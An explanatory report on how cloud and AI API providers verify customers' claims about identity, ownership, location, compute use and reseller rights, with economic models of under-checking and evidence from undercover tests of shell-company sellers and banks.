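# Verifying customer claims about compute and model access at cloud and API providers

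## Who makes which claims, and to whom

Companies that rent out computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence (AI), or sell access to finished AI models, act largely on what their customers tell them. A customer gives a company name and address, describes a project, and may state that it has the right to offer a certain model to others. Each of these is a customer claim, meaning a statement the provider relies on when it grants access to compute or to a model. Verifying a claim means establishing whether it is true by some means other than the customer's word.

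Governments care who rents computing power because they restrict exports of the fastest AI chips, and a company that may not buy those chips may try to rent them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), firms headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Dangerous use is a separate worry. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists automated cyberattacks and help for non-experts with biological weapons among the things that future models might make possible. Model developers want to stop rivals from copying their work by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation requires a great many outputs, so a rival needs many accounts and may open them under false names.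 Ordinary buyers also have a stake, because they have few ways to tell whether the model they paid for produced the answer.

Much of the vocabulary comes from banking. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a bank establishes who a client is and who owns it, before and during the relationship, to keep criminal money out. Egan and Heim proposed requiring the same checks of companies that rent out AI compute. The analogy is limited because a bank sees every payment it carries out, while a cloud company mostly cannot read what is on the machines it rents out.

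### The chain from chip to user

The chain starts with a chip maker, which sells AI accelerators (chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs) to server makers and data-centre operators. The chip maker knows the buyer's name and a delivery address, but learns little more after delivery. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it.

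A data-centre operator supplies the building, power, cooling and network connections. Often the same company rents out the machines as a cloud provider. When the two are separate, the operator can see the racks and how much electricity they use, but only the cloud provider can see who is renting the machines.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) reviewed cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed several providers for *Governing Through the Cloud*. Providers already hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses people log in from. They know which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours, and they monitor power consumption and traffic between machines to keep the service running well. They deliberately build their systems so that they typically cannot keep or inspect customers' code and training data. Some of the largest AI companies run their own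 data centres, so no outsider receives a claim from them. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its usage as internal.

A reseller may sit between the cloud company and the people who run the jobs, renting capacity in bulk and renting it out in smaller amounts. The cloud company can see the reseller's account, bill and machines, but any record of who uses those machines is in the reseller's own books.

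A model developer sells access to its models and, unless it owns its data centres, is also a cloud customer. It sells mostly through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. When the developer sells directly, it has the customer's account details and handles every prompt and answer. That changes when an intermediary (a cloud, a reseller or a routing service between the maker of a chip or model and its final user) takes over the sale.

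On Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon's cloud business AWS, the developer of a model doesn't see logs, prompts or answers. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the developer hands over its software, and AWS copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates and the developer can't access. For three recent Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), AWS's *Data retention* page adds that AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them. The developer requires this review before it lets anyone use the models, but it doesn't receive the material, so it has to rely on AWS to carry out the review. In June 2026 AWS still documented a setting under which it would share such data with developers, and required that setting for certain models. By November it described the setting as a legacy and stated that it shares no content.

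AWS also offers Anthropic's models through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the prompts and answers and AWS handles the billing and identity data. Connecting a suspicious prompt with a paying customer may therefore require data from both companies, whereas on Bedrock AWS holds all of this data and Anthropic holds none.

Routing services such as OpenRouter add another layer by passing an application's request to one of several companies that host the model. The application can, but need not, attach an identifier for each of its users, and the identifier can be any string. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, the service mixes the identifier into a hash, a scrambled code, and never forwards the original. A host could use such a code to block one abusive user without cutting off the whole application, but could not learn from it who that user is. OpenRouter's overview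 of hosts' policies lists some that keep no prompts after processing, some that keep them only to prevent abuse, and others that store them for a stated period.

The user at the end of the chain sees only a model's name on a web page, a price, and the answers, which is less than anyone else in the chain sees.

### What customers claim

Identity is the most familiar claim a customer makes, but it is not the most informative on its own. A company registered in Singapore may give its true name, address and registration number and still be wholly owned by a parent in Shenzhen. In that case the important fact is the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. For this reason, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, requires chip exporters and data centres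 to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership.

Claims about location can concern where the chips are or where the person using them is, and the two are easily confused. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of an American chip, lawfully installed in an overseas data centre, that never moves while a customer in a restricted country logs in and rents its power. The operator's claim about the chip is true, but the restricted customer can still use its computing power. This is known as remote access, a term the US rule does not define. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the term to mean using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology itself.

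A claim about the amount of compute can refer to capacity held or to work done, which are measured in different units. US export law measures capacity by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A shipment's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, according to the regulation text that CustomsMobile reposted in August 2026. The November rule applies to data centres that give companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000, so 750 of them have an aggregate TPP of 12 million.

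Computing work is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Those 750 chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty days at full speed, though real jobs run slower. A customer can hide the scale of its work in two obvious ways. It can spread the work over several providers, so that each sees only a modest account, or it can report the total truthfully but lie about how the work was divided. Heim and colleagues imagine a developer who must notify the government before training any model above a certain size. The developer trains one large model but tells its provider that it trained several small ones, for which the bill would be the same.

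That last example is close to a claim about purpose. A customer may say that it is a security firm that a bank has asked to look for weaknesses in its systems. The same requests from someone else would be preparation for a theft. Purpose also matters under the US export rule, which exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media use to choose what to show people. A data centre that relies on the exemption must therefore judge what its tenant's chips are computing. Legal 500 adds that the exemption does not cover systems that incorporate generative models.

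Providers ask about purpose, sometimes only lightly. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) that customers could start using most models at once, but that Anthropic's still required a one-time form about the intended use. Classmethod's Japanese guide to the form, *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください*, reproduces AWS's note that access is granted immediately after submission, which leaves no time for anyone to review the answer carefully. The form still has some value afterwards, because the provider can compare the customer's later use with the stated purpose.

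Finally, a customer may claim the right to use or resell a named model. Suppose a small company opens an ordinary developer account and then sells discounted access to the model through a website. It has claimed to be a normal user when dealing with the model's developer, and it claims to be a legitimate source when dealing with its own buyers. If the model's developer never gave permission, the company is an unauthorised reseller. Some writers call such a service a shadow API, a relay or a transfer station.

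Every reseller, authorised or not, makes claims to both its supplier and its customers. It vouches to the supplier for itself and for people the supplier has never met. Anthropic's commercial terms for Bedrock, in a copy from January 2025, require the customer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its own users follow the acceptable-use policy, and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page also makes the customer responsible for what its end users put in. Chip exporters face the same problem one level up. The US agency expects them to keep records of the KYC checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, and to treat a refusal to supply the information as a red flag that they must resolve before shipping. These arrangements give the supplier somebody to blame, but the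 supplier learns about the end users only if the reseller has actually checked them.

The reseller also claims to its customers that they are getting the model, version and amount of capacity it advertises. Here the buyer is the one who cannot see what is being provided.

### Grounds for a check

A provider can check a customer's claim against documents the customer supplies, records the provider already holds, or measurements the provider makes for that purpose. These sources differ mainly in how much control the customer has over them.

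| Claim | Documents | Records already held | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Identity papers, company registration, ownership statements | Billing address, card and bank details, login addresses | Comparing a live photograph with an identity card; nothing comparable for ownership |
| Location | Delivery papers, data-centre lease | Login addresses, time zones | Timing of signals to and from the chip |
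| Amount of compute | Customer's declaration | Chips rented and hours billed | Power draw, chip utilisation, timed test jobs |
| Purpose | Use-case form, evidence of a legitimate project | Size and type of the machines ordered | Workload classification; review of prompts where the terms allow it |
| Right to a model | Contract or letter from the developer | The developer's own list of resellers | Test questions that help tell one model from another |

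The weakness of documents is that the customer chooses which ones to provide. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of the ordinary account information. A customer who sets up a real shell company can submit genuine papers without forging anything. For high-risk clients, banks go further and may commission intelligence reports on the owners. Heim and colleagues think compute providers may need to do the same when a well-funded customer is actively hiding its identity. This is conceivable for a customer who rents ten thousand chips, but not for one who spends twenty dollars a month on an API.

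Billing records are much more reliable because the provider measures the usage itself. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these records highly difficult or impossible to alter. A provider can use the chips and hours billed to calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed on its machines. It cannot tell from the bill what the machines were doing or for whom.

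Measurement can help a provider check a customer's claims. In workload classification, the provider uses data such as power draw and the pattern of traffic between machines to infer whether a job is training, inference (running a finished model) or something else, without reading the customer's data. A customer can disguise a job, though doing so would probably slow it down. In attestation, hardware produces a signed record of what it is and what software it runs. The signature comes from a key inside the chip, so the provider has to trust the chip's design and its maker.

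Evidence about a customer is most useful when the provider compares one piece with another. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a developer who uses much more compute than its stated project would require. Neither the project description nor the usage record is suspicious on its own.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any check can fail by admitting a customer whose claim is untrue (false acceptance) or by refusing one whose claim is true (false rejection). Stricter rules usually reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. For example, a provider that demands ownership papers going back three levels will catch some shell companies, but it will also turn away honest firms that cannot produce the papers in time.

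Because most customers are honest, even a fairly accurate check can wrongly reject many of them. If ten of a provider's 10,000 customers are lying, a check that misses 5% of liars and wrongly flags 5% of honest customers will flag nine or ten liars and about 500 honest customers, or about fifty wrong flags for every correct one. For this sort of reason, Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in classifying workloads may be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

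Under the proposed remedy, a provider would first exclude customers whose machines are too small to train a leading model. It would then compare the few remaining customers' declarations with their usage, and have people review cases where the automatic result is doubtful. This suits checks on very large training runs, where the relevant customers can be identified by size. It is much less useful against stolen or resold model access, because someone copying a model can spread the work over many small accounts.

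## What economic models predict about skipped checks

A provider that can check a customer's claim may still choose not to. Its choice depends on how much the check would cost and save it, but the case for checking also depends on how a customer with a false claim could harm other people. The following example uses illustrative dollar figures, not data from a real provider, to show how much the provider's incentive to check can differ from the overall case for checking.

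### One provider's decision

When a few applicants make false claims, a provider can either admit everyone or check each applicant first. Which option is better depends on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of applicants whose claim is false | 2% |
| c | Cost of checking one applicant | $5 |
| f | Share of honest applicants whom the check drives away | 3% |
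| m | Profit from each customer | $1,000 |
| L | Loss that a false customer causes the provider | $1,500 |
| H | Harm that a false customer causes others | $200,000 |

Assume for now that the check is perfect and catches every false applicant. A provider that skips it earns m on everybody, because false customers pay their bills too, and loses L on the false ones. That comes to m − qL, or $970 per applicant. A provider that checks keeps only the honest applicants who put up with the check, and it pays c for every applicant. It earns (1 − q)(1 − f)m − c, or $945.60. Checking is the better choice only if

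q(L − m) > c + (1 − q)fm

The left side is the net loss the provider avoids by turning false customers away, which here is 2% of $500, or $10. The right side is the cost of the check plus the profit lost on honest applicants who leave, which here is $5 plus $29.40, or $34.40. The provider is therefore $24.40 per applicant better off if it doesn't check.

Society's loss also includes H, the harm to others, so L + H replaces L. The left side becomes 2% of $200,500, or $4,010, while the right side stays at $34.40. With 10,000 applicants, the provider saves $244,000 by skipping the check, and the 200 false customers it admits do $40 million of harm to others.

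The $200,000 value for H is the hardest of these figures to defend, but the conclusion barely depends on it, because private and social interests diverge whenever H exceeds $1,220. The comparison also ignores what honest customers lose when they leave. Each would have to lose about $135,000 before the check stopped being worthwhile for society, and many would lose little because they could switch to a rival.

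Whether L exceeds m matters much more. A customer who pays with a stolen card costs the provider money, but a shell company that rents chips for a barred parent and pays on time brings in m and costs the provider nothing unless a regulator finds out. If the provider expects L to stay below m, the left side is negative and no check is worth paying for, however cheap it is and however many applicants are lying. We would therefore expect providers to guard well against payment fraud and less well against hidden ownership.

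In this example, most of the cost of checking comes from losing honest customers. A check that drove away fewer than one honest applicant in 200 would pay for itself. Providers therefore have a reason to compare login and billing addresses, a check customers never notice, before asking for ownership papers.

### When refused applicants try elsewhere

A real check misses some people, and those it catches can apply to another provider. If 20 providers each independently catch 90% of false applicants, the chance that all 20 refuse the same applicant is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The other 88% get in somewhere, and more than half of all false applicants are in by the seventh application. If the providers share their refusals and treat them as binding, a refusal by the first provider applies at all 20, and only 10% get in.

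Twenty providers may be too many to assume for the largest jobs, because Heim and colleagues thought it would be hard to find more than ten with enough capacity. With ten providers, about 65% of false applicants get in. For access to finished models, there may be more than 20 providers, because a reseller of API calls needs no data centre.

The 88% also depends on the checks being independent, which they probably are not. Providers look at the same kinds of documents and may buy the same identity-checking software. At the opposite extreme, every provider would catch the same nine in ten false applicants, who are clumsy, and miss the same one in ten, who are well prepared. Each provider would still catch 90%, but only 10% would get in, whether they applied once or 20 times, and sharing refusals would not help. Something in between is more plausible. If four-fifths of false applicants are clumsy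 and one-fifth are well prepared, and each provider catches 99% of the first group and 54% of the second, it still catches 90% overall, and about 35% of false applicants get in within 20 attempts.

Applicants can also learn from a refusal. A firm that fails because of a mismatched address will correct the address before it applies again, so its chances may improve each time. It may also come back under a new name. A binding list works only if providers still recognise the applicant, which requires them to check who owns the company.

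One careful provider achieves much less when the applicants it refuses can try elsewhere. Suppose one of the 20 providers checks perfectly, and everyone it refuses applies to the other 19. If each of those catches 90% of them, about 13.5% never get in anywhere, and the social benefit of the careful provider's check falls from $4,010 per applicant to about $540. If the others each catch only half, almost everyone gets in and the benefit is less than one cent. The careful provider still pays $5 per check and loses honest customers to its rivals.

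A refusal can do some good even if the applicant eventually succeeds. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, treats rules on cloud access as a way of raising the cost of a dangerous capability, so that people who value it only slightly above its cost give up. If checks catch 90% of attempts, an applicant who can keep trying needs ten attempts on average. At $500 per attempt in fees and paperwork, access costs an extra $5,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a company that plans to spend millions on computing. In Sytsma's framework, the cost of reproducing a given capability tends to fall over time, so more people have a reason to acquire it and the rule gradually becomes less effective. Sytsma concludes that such rules help for a limited period, which is longer if enforcement costs grow slowly as the number of people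 to watch rises.

Large buyers do look for other routes when one is closed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a newspaper report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. It also describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, the Chinese technology company, access to 15,000 B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider. Renting this way was lawful at the time, and neither company needed to lie about who it was. The cases are good evidence that demand moves across borders, but little evidence of how often a customer who has lied to one provider succeeds with the next.

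### Three problems called a commons

People use the word "commons" for three different problems, and customer checks involve all of them.

The best-known model is the overuse of a shared resource. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) retells Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument about herders on an open pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so together they overgraze it. Free trials of AI models are open to similar abuse. If a trial costs the developer $10 and one honest newcomer in 20 becomes a customer worth $400, an honest trial brings in $20 on average, and the developer gains from the offer as long as fewer than half of the accounts are false. Anyone who opens a false account gets a whole trial and has little reason to care that it pushes the share of false accounts closer to half. Once the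 share passes half, the developer closes the offer to everyone.

A shared list of refused applicants is a public good that providers are likely to undersupply. Twenty providers can consult the list as easily as one, but a provider that adds an entry pays for the work and may be sued if the entry is wrong, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public. Each provider would therefore rather use other providers' entries than contribute its own.

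In a weakest-link problem, the least careful participant determines how well everyone is protected. The usual example is a low island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) wrote that economists had traditionally assumed the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute, when in some situations it is the smallest contribution and in others the largest. A correction (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets. The "best-shot" rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, might describe research on detecting false accounts, because one good published method serves the whole industry.

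Customer checks are close to the weakest-link case but can be worse. If false applicants know which provider is laxest and apply there, the market stops only the share that provider catches. If they don't know but can try every provider, and the checks are independent, the share stopped is the product of all the catch rates, so 20 providers that each stop 90% of false applicants can together stop only 12%.

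The rule affects how tempted people are to leave the work to others. When contributions add up, each person can rely on the rest. Under the weakest-link rule, a landowner who builds a lower flood barrier than his neighbours floods himself along with them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with players who moved in turn. As predicted, players left the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

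That result is only mildly reassuring about cloud companies. Players in such a game all benefit from the common good, but most of the harm in the example falls on people outside the industry. A provider also usually cannot see how carefully its rivals check customers' claims.

Even providers that share in the harm may fail to prevent it. Suppose every false customer who gets in anywhere leads to stricter regulation that costs each provider $2,000. If all its rivals check perfectly, a provider's check saves it 2% of $2,000, or $40 per applicant, which is more than the $24.40 it loses by checking. If one rival admits everyone, the false applicants end up there, the regulation comes anyway and the check saves nothing. Each provider therefore checks if it expects all the others to, and otherwise doesn't. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study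 weakest-link goods whose contributors know only their own costs. They too find several equilibria, or outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and show that even the best one is inefficient.

### What to expect in the market

If this reasoning is right, false customers should concentrate at lax providers, and those providers may profit as a result. In the example, a careful provider with 1,000 applicants turns away 20 false ones and loses about 29 honest ones. If they all go to a lax rival, the false customers cost the rival $10,000 net and the honest ones bring in $29,400. Researchers could test the prediction by making the same suspicious request to many providers, as they have done with shell-company agents and DNA suppliers. This would give better evidence than the rival's own records, because a company that doesn't check its customers will find few false ones.

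Providers are also likely to share fewer refusals than would be good for everyone. A provider that has turned a customer away has already protected itself, and it gains nothing by helping a rival avoid the same loss. Where L is below m, the rival may not want to act on the warning, since the refused customer is profitable.

Providers also have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing refusals. Suppose each provider refuses 3% of honest applicants by mistake. Without sharing, nearly all of them get in at the second provider they try, but a binding shared list would shut them out everywhere. If 200 of 10,000 first-time applicants lie and providers catch 90% of them, the list would contain 180 liars and 294 honest applicants, so most names would be there by mistake. Competitors who agree not to serve someone may also break competition law. Egan and Heim recommended that the US government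 publish guidance on how cloud providers can exchange information under antitrust law. A lack of sharing is consistent with the model, but on its own it is weak evidence that providers are shirking.

The model also suggests that honest users will lose cheap and easy access, with small users losing it first. A student whose business is worth $20 to a provider is not worth admitting unchecked if 2% of student accounts are false and each one costs $1,500, because the expected loss is $30 per account. The provider will either ask every student for identification or end the offer. This prediction is difficult to test from prices alone. A developer may close a free trial because chips are scarce, and a reseller's low price may come from false accounts or from an ordinary bulk discount.

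### Padded orders in a shortage

A shortage gives even customers with nothing to hide a reason to overstate how much capacity they need. In 1997 the economists Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed inflated orders as one cause of the exaggerated swings in demand that suppliers see. For example, two customers each need 100 units of computing capacity, and a provider with only 150 divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 100, each gets 75. If one orders 200, it gets 100 and the other gets 50, so the other has an incentive to order 200 next time. If both order 200, each gets 75 again, and the provider sees orders for 400 units when the real need is 200.

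An identity check would not catch this, because both customers are who they say they are. The provider may still build too much capacity based on their orders. A customer with more capacity than it needs may also rent out the surplus to people the provider has never checked.

Customers are less likely to pad their orders if they must pay for the extra units. If supply rises to 300 units before delivery, the provider can fill orders for 200 and 100 in full, and the customer that ordered 200 but needs only 100 must pay for 100 units it can't use. Padding is therefore attractive only if customers expect the shortage to last or can cancel without charge. Deposits and binding contracts make padding less attractive. A provider could also ration by past use, which a customer can't inflate by asking for more, although this favours established customers over new ones.

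### One job split among many accounts

A customer can also understate its needs by posing as several customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an example from a game-theoretic model that Alvin Moon and colleagues published at RAND in 2025. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, such as a regulator's choice of what to monitor and a developer's choice of how to avoid it. In the example, a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

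The arithmetic is right, and the pieces are small. One server with eight chips, each performing 1,000 trillion operations a second, can perform 10²² FLOP in about two weeks at full speed, or five weeks at 40% of full speed. Fifty-eight customers each renting one server for a month would hardly stand out at a large cloud company.

If the developer runs all 58 jobs under one account, the bill shows the total, so a limit per customer catches what a limit per job misses. To avoid the customer limit, the developer needs accounts under many names, which KYC checks can help detect. Ansari reports that the RAND analysis recommends combining compute measurements with methods such as KYC, which do not depend on a compute threshold. If 20 providers check independently and each catches 90% of false identities, as in the earlier example, at least one provider would accept about 51 of the 58. If providers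 shared refusals and had to honor them, about six would be accepted.

Splitting also has technical drawbacks. The developer can run the jobs one after another, each starting from the previous job's partly trained model, but this takes a long time. It can also run them side by side and periodically combine their results. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. BLOOM has 176 billion, so these results make the method credible but don't establish that it would work at BLOOM's size.

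The threat is smaller when the reporting threshold is high. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer who wanted to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP below that threshold would have to split it into at least ten pieces, each using about 1,300 of the same chips at full speed for three months. The developer would be a major customer wherever it ran a piece, and it would have few providers to choose from.

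### Ways to make checks pay

The most direct remedy is liability, which makes the provider pay for some of the harm. In the example, the provider would start checking if each false customer cost it about $1,220 more. That is about 0.6% of H, so a one-in-150 chance of paying for the whole harm would be enough. If the law excuses a provider that made a reasonable check, the provider also has less reason to turn away applicants who look slightly unusual.

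Liability works only on companies that a court can reach and that have something to lose. A reseller with few assets can close and reopen under another name. If the law made five of the 20 providers check perfectly and left the other 15 as they were, the share of false applicants who get in would fall only from 88% to 79%. Egan and Heim similarly argued that a US scheme would need consistent international standards to be effective in the long term.

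The risk to its reputation could also give a provider reason to check customers, without a court. Suppose each false customer carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a scandal that costs the provider $2 million. The expected loss is $2,000 per false customer, which is enough to justify the check. This assumes that somebody finds out and that the people the provider depends on care. Ordinary cloud customers may not care much, because another customer's false claims do them no harm. Chip makers, model developers and regulators have more reason to care and can withhold something the provider needs. An unauthorised reseller that changes its name every few months has little reputation to lose.

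A club with entry rules would formalise that pressure. RAND has outlined an industry consortium that certifies compliant firms, as one of several models for improving AI developers' own security. A similar body could certify providers that check their customers. Checking costs $24.40 per applicant, and membership would have to be worth more than that. It might be, if chip makers supplied only members or developers allowed only members to resell their models. The club would still have a weakest-link problem among its members, so it would need to audit them. It would also need outside supervision, because established companies could use the entry rules to keep out new competitors.

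People have often concluded from Hardin's argument that only private ownership or an outside authority can save a shared resource. Garrido-Merchán contrasts this view with the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and pastures that their users had managed themselves, some for centuries. Hardin's pasture was open to anyone, whereas these communities decided who could use the resource and on what terms. Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share, including clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, penalties that grow with the offence, and a quick, inexpensive way to settle disputes.

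Some of Ostrom's conditions would suit a shared list of refusals well. Providers could agree on who may read and add to the list, let auditors inspect their checks, and suspend careless members briefly before resorting to expulsion. A quick appeal would help honest firms listed by mistake. Another condition is that outsiders do not interfere with the users' right to organise, so competition authorities would have to permit the arrangement.

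The comparison is weakest on who suffers when someone cheats. Irrigators notice when a neighbour takes too much water, because their own fields go dry. Most victims of a customer's false claims would not belong to an association of cloud providers, so even a well-run association could adopt rules that protect its members from L and do little about H.

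## Undercover tests of intermediaries in other industries

Researchers can test whether companies check their customers by posing as customers, sending similar requests to many sellers and recording what each one asks for. This works better than asking the companies, because those that skip the check have reason to hide it. The largest tests of this kind looked at firms that set up companies for clients, and then at banks. Under international rules, both are supposed to know who their clients are.

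### Shell companies by email

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Buyers can get one online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, usually through a corporate service provider, a firm that files the paperwork. Most shell companies serve lawful purposes, but one with an untraceable owner is useful for laundering money or evading sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, therefore wants authorities to be able to find the beneficial owner. In practice, they can do so only if the firm that sold the company asked the buyer for proof of identity.

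To see whether these firms ask, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent emails to 3,773 of them in 182 countries, 7,466 emails in all, for *Global Shell Games*. The senders were 21 fictitious consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked about the price, and nearly all asked which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers asked again if a reply didn't mention documents, but they never bought a company.

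They randomly assigned different versions of the email to firms, so if results differed by more than chance would explain, they could attribute the difference to the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the baseline consultant and added a sentence about the FATF's rule, about penalties, or about paying extra for confidentiality.

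Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identity documents, and 48%, including these firms, did not ask for a certified copy of a government photo ID. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller breakdown, with a slightly lower total of 7,146 emails. Of the 2,781 replies, about 27% were refusals, 25% asked for certified identification, 26% asked for something weaker and 22% asked for nothing. Among the firms that did not refuse, three in ten would have sold a company without identifying the buyer.

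The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 12 firms in the international sample, or 11 in a separate sample of American firms, before one offered an untraceable company. At the international rate, a customer who wrote to 20 firms would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one such offer.

More than nine in ten emails therefore failed to produce an untraceable company, which is similar to the 90% catch rate in the previous section's worked example. But most failed because nobody answered, and a customer loses almost nothing when an email goes unanswered. To check whether firms were deliberately ignoring people who seemed suspicious, the researchers sent a harmless follow-up asking only whether the firm was still in business. More than 90% of the firms that had never replied ignored that too.

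### Risk, law and money

The table shows how firms in the international sample responded to six versions of the email, as a percentage of emails sent. The baseline version went out 1,118 times and each of the others about 400 times.

| Version | No reply | Refused | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| FATF rule mentioned | 48.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 |
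| Penalties mentioned | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
| Extra payment offered | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

Signs of terrorism made firms more cautious. Offers without identification fell from 8.7% to 5.4%, and the share of unanswered emails rose by 13 percentage points, so some firms evidently avoided customers by not replying. Signs of corruption did not change the share of offers without identification.

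Findley and colleagues were particularly worried that firms asked for certified identification less often when the customer looked corrupt. Most of that drop occurred because fewer firms replied to him. Among firms that replied, 34% asked the baseline consultant for certified documents, 33% asked the one who looked corrupt, and 37% asked the one who looked like a terrorist financier. The comparison is rough because the wording also affected which firms replied. Still, it suggests that firms willing to deal with a risky customer treated him much like anyone else, whereas the FATF expects them to apply more scrutiny.

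Offering extra money had a more ambiguous effect than the researchers' conclusion that many firms "can be bribed" suggests. Requests for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2% of emails, a statistically significant drop. Offers of service without identification also fell, though that drop could be due to chance. The money may have led some firms to check identity less strictly, but there is no sign that it led more of them to skip the check.

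Telling firms about the FATF's rule had no clear effect, so ignorance of the rule was probably not the main problem. In the American sample, offers without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6% when the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforces disclosure. But only two of the 553 emails that mentioned the tax authority led to a request for certified documents, while unanswered emails rose from 73% to 80%. The threat of a domestic enforcer apparently led some firms to avoid the customer, which usually costs less than identifying him.

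### Where sellers were strict

Firms in tax havens were the strictest. A customer would have needed about 25 approaches there to get an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In eight places, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas, no firm offered an untraceable company. In the American sample, 274 of 660 replies included no request for documents, and only ten included a request for certified ones. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found firms in OECD countries less compliant than those in developing countries, but it shares authors with the original study, so the evidence is not fully independent.

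The researchers credit regulation for the good results, since several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records. Findley and colleagues found some support for this when they compared the results with the laws in force in 2010. Places with stricter rules on financial secrecy tended to have more compliant firms, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Firms in the United States stood out for checking much less than would be expected from the country's laws.

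This pattern matters more than the global average to a customer who wants to avoid checks, because strict sellers were concentrated in certain countries and he could improve his odds by contacting sellers elsewhere. A place's reputation would have been a poor guide, since many people would have wrongly expected a Cayman Islands firm to ask fewer questions than one in Delaware.

The same team repeated the test in 2020–21 with more than 5,400 emails. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers had searched more thoroughly for firms the second time, and some of the original firms had closed, so the small increase may not mean that standards fell. But the results show no clear improvement, even though several governments had set up public registers of beneficial owners over the previous decade. Findley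 and colleagues found a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", in the British register. These registers did not verify what companies entered, so they added another document that the customer controls.

### Banks

Banks have much larger compliance departments than the firms that sell shell companies, and regulators watch them more closely. To test banks, Findley, Nielson and Sharman legally set up real companies and wrote to banks to ask for accounts. They used real names and true figures because a false statement to a bank could count as fraud in many countries. For a similar reason, they dropped a plan to offer banks extra payment for skipping the required documents. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (2020) describes the design and first results.

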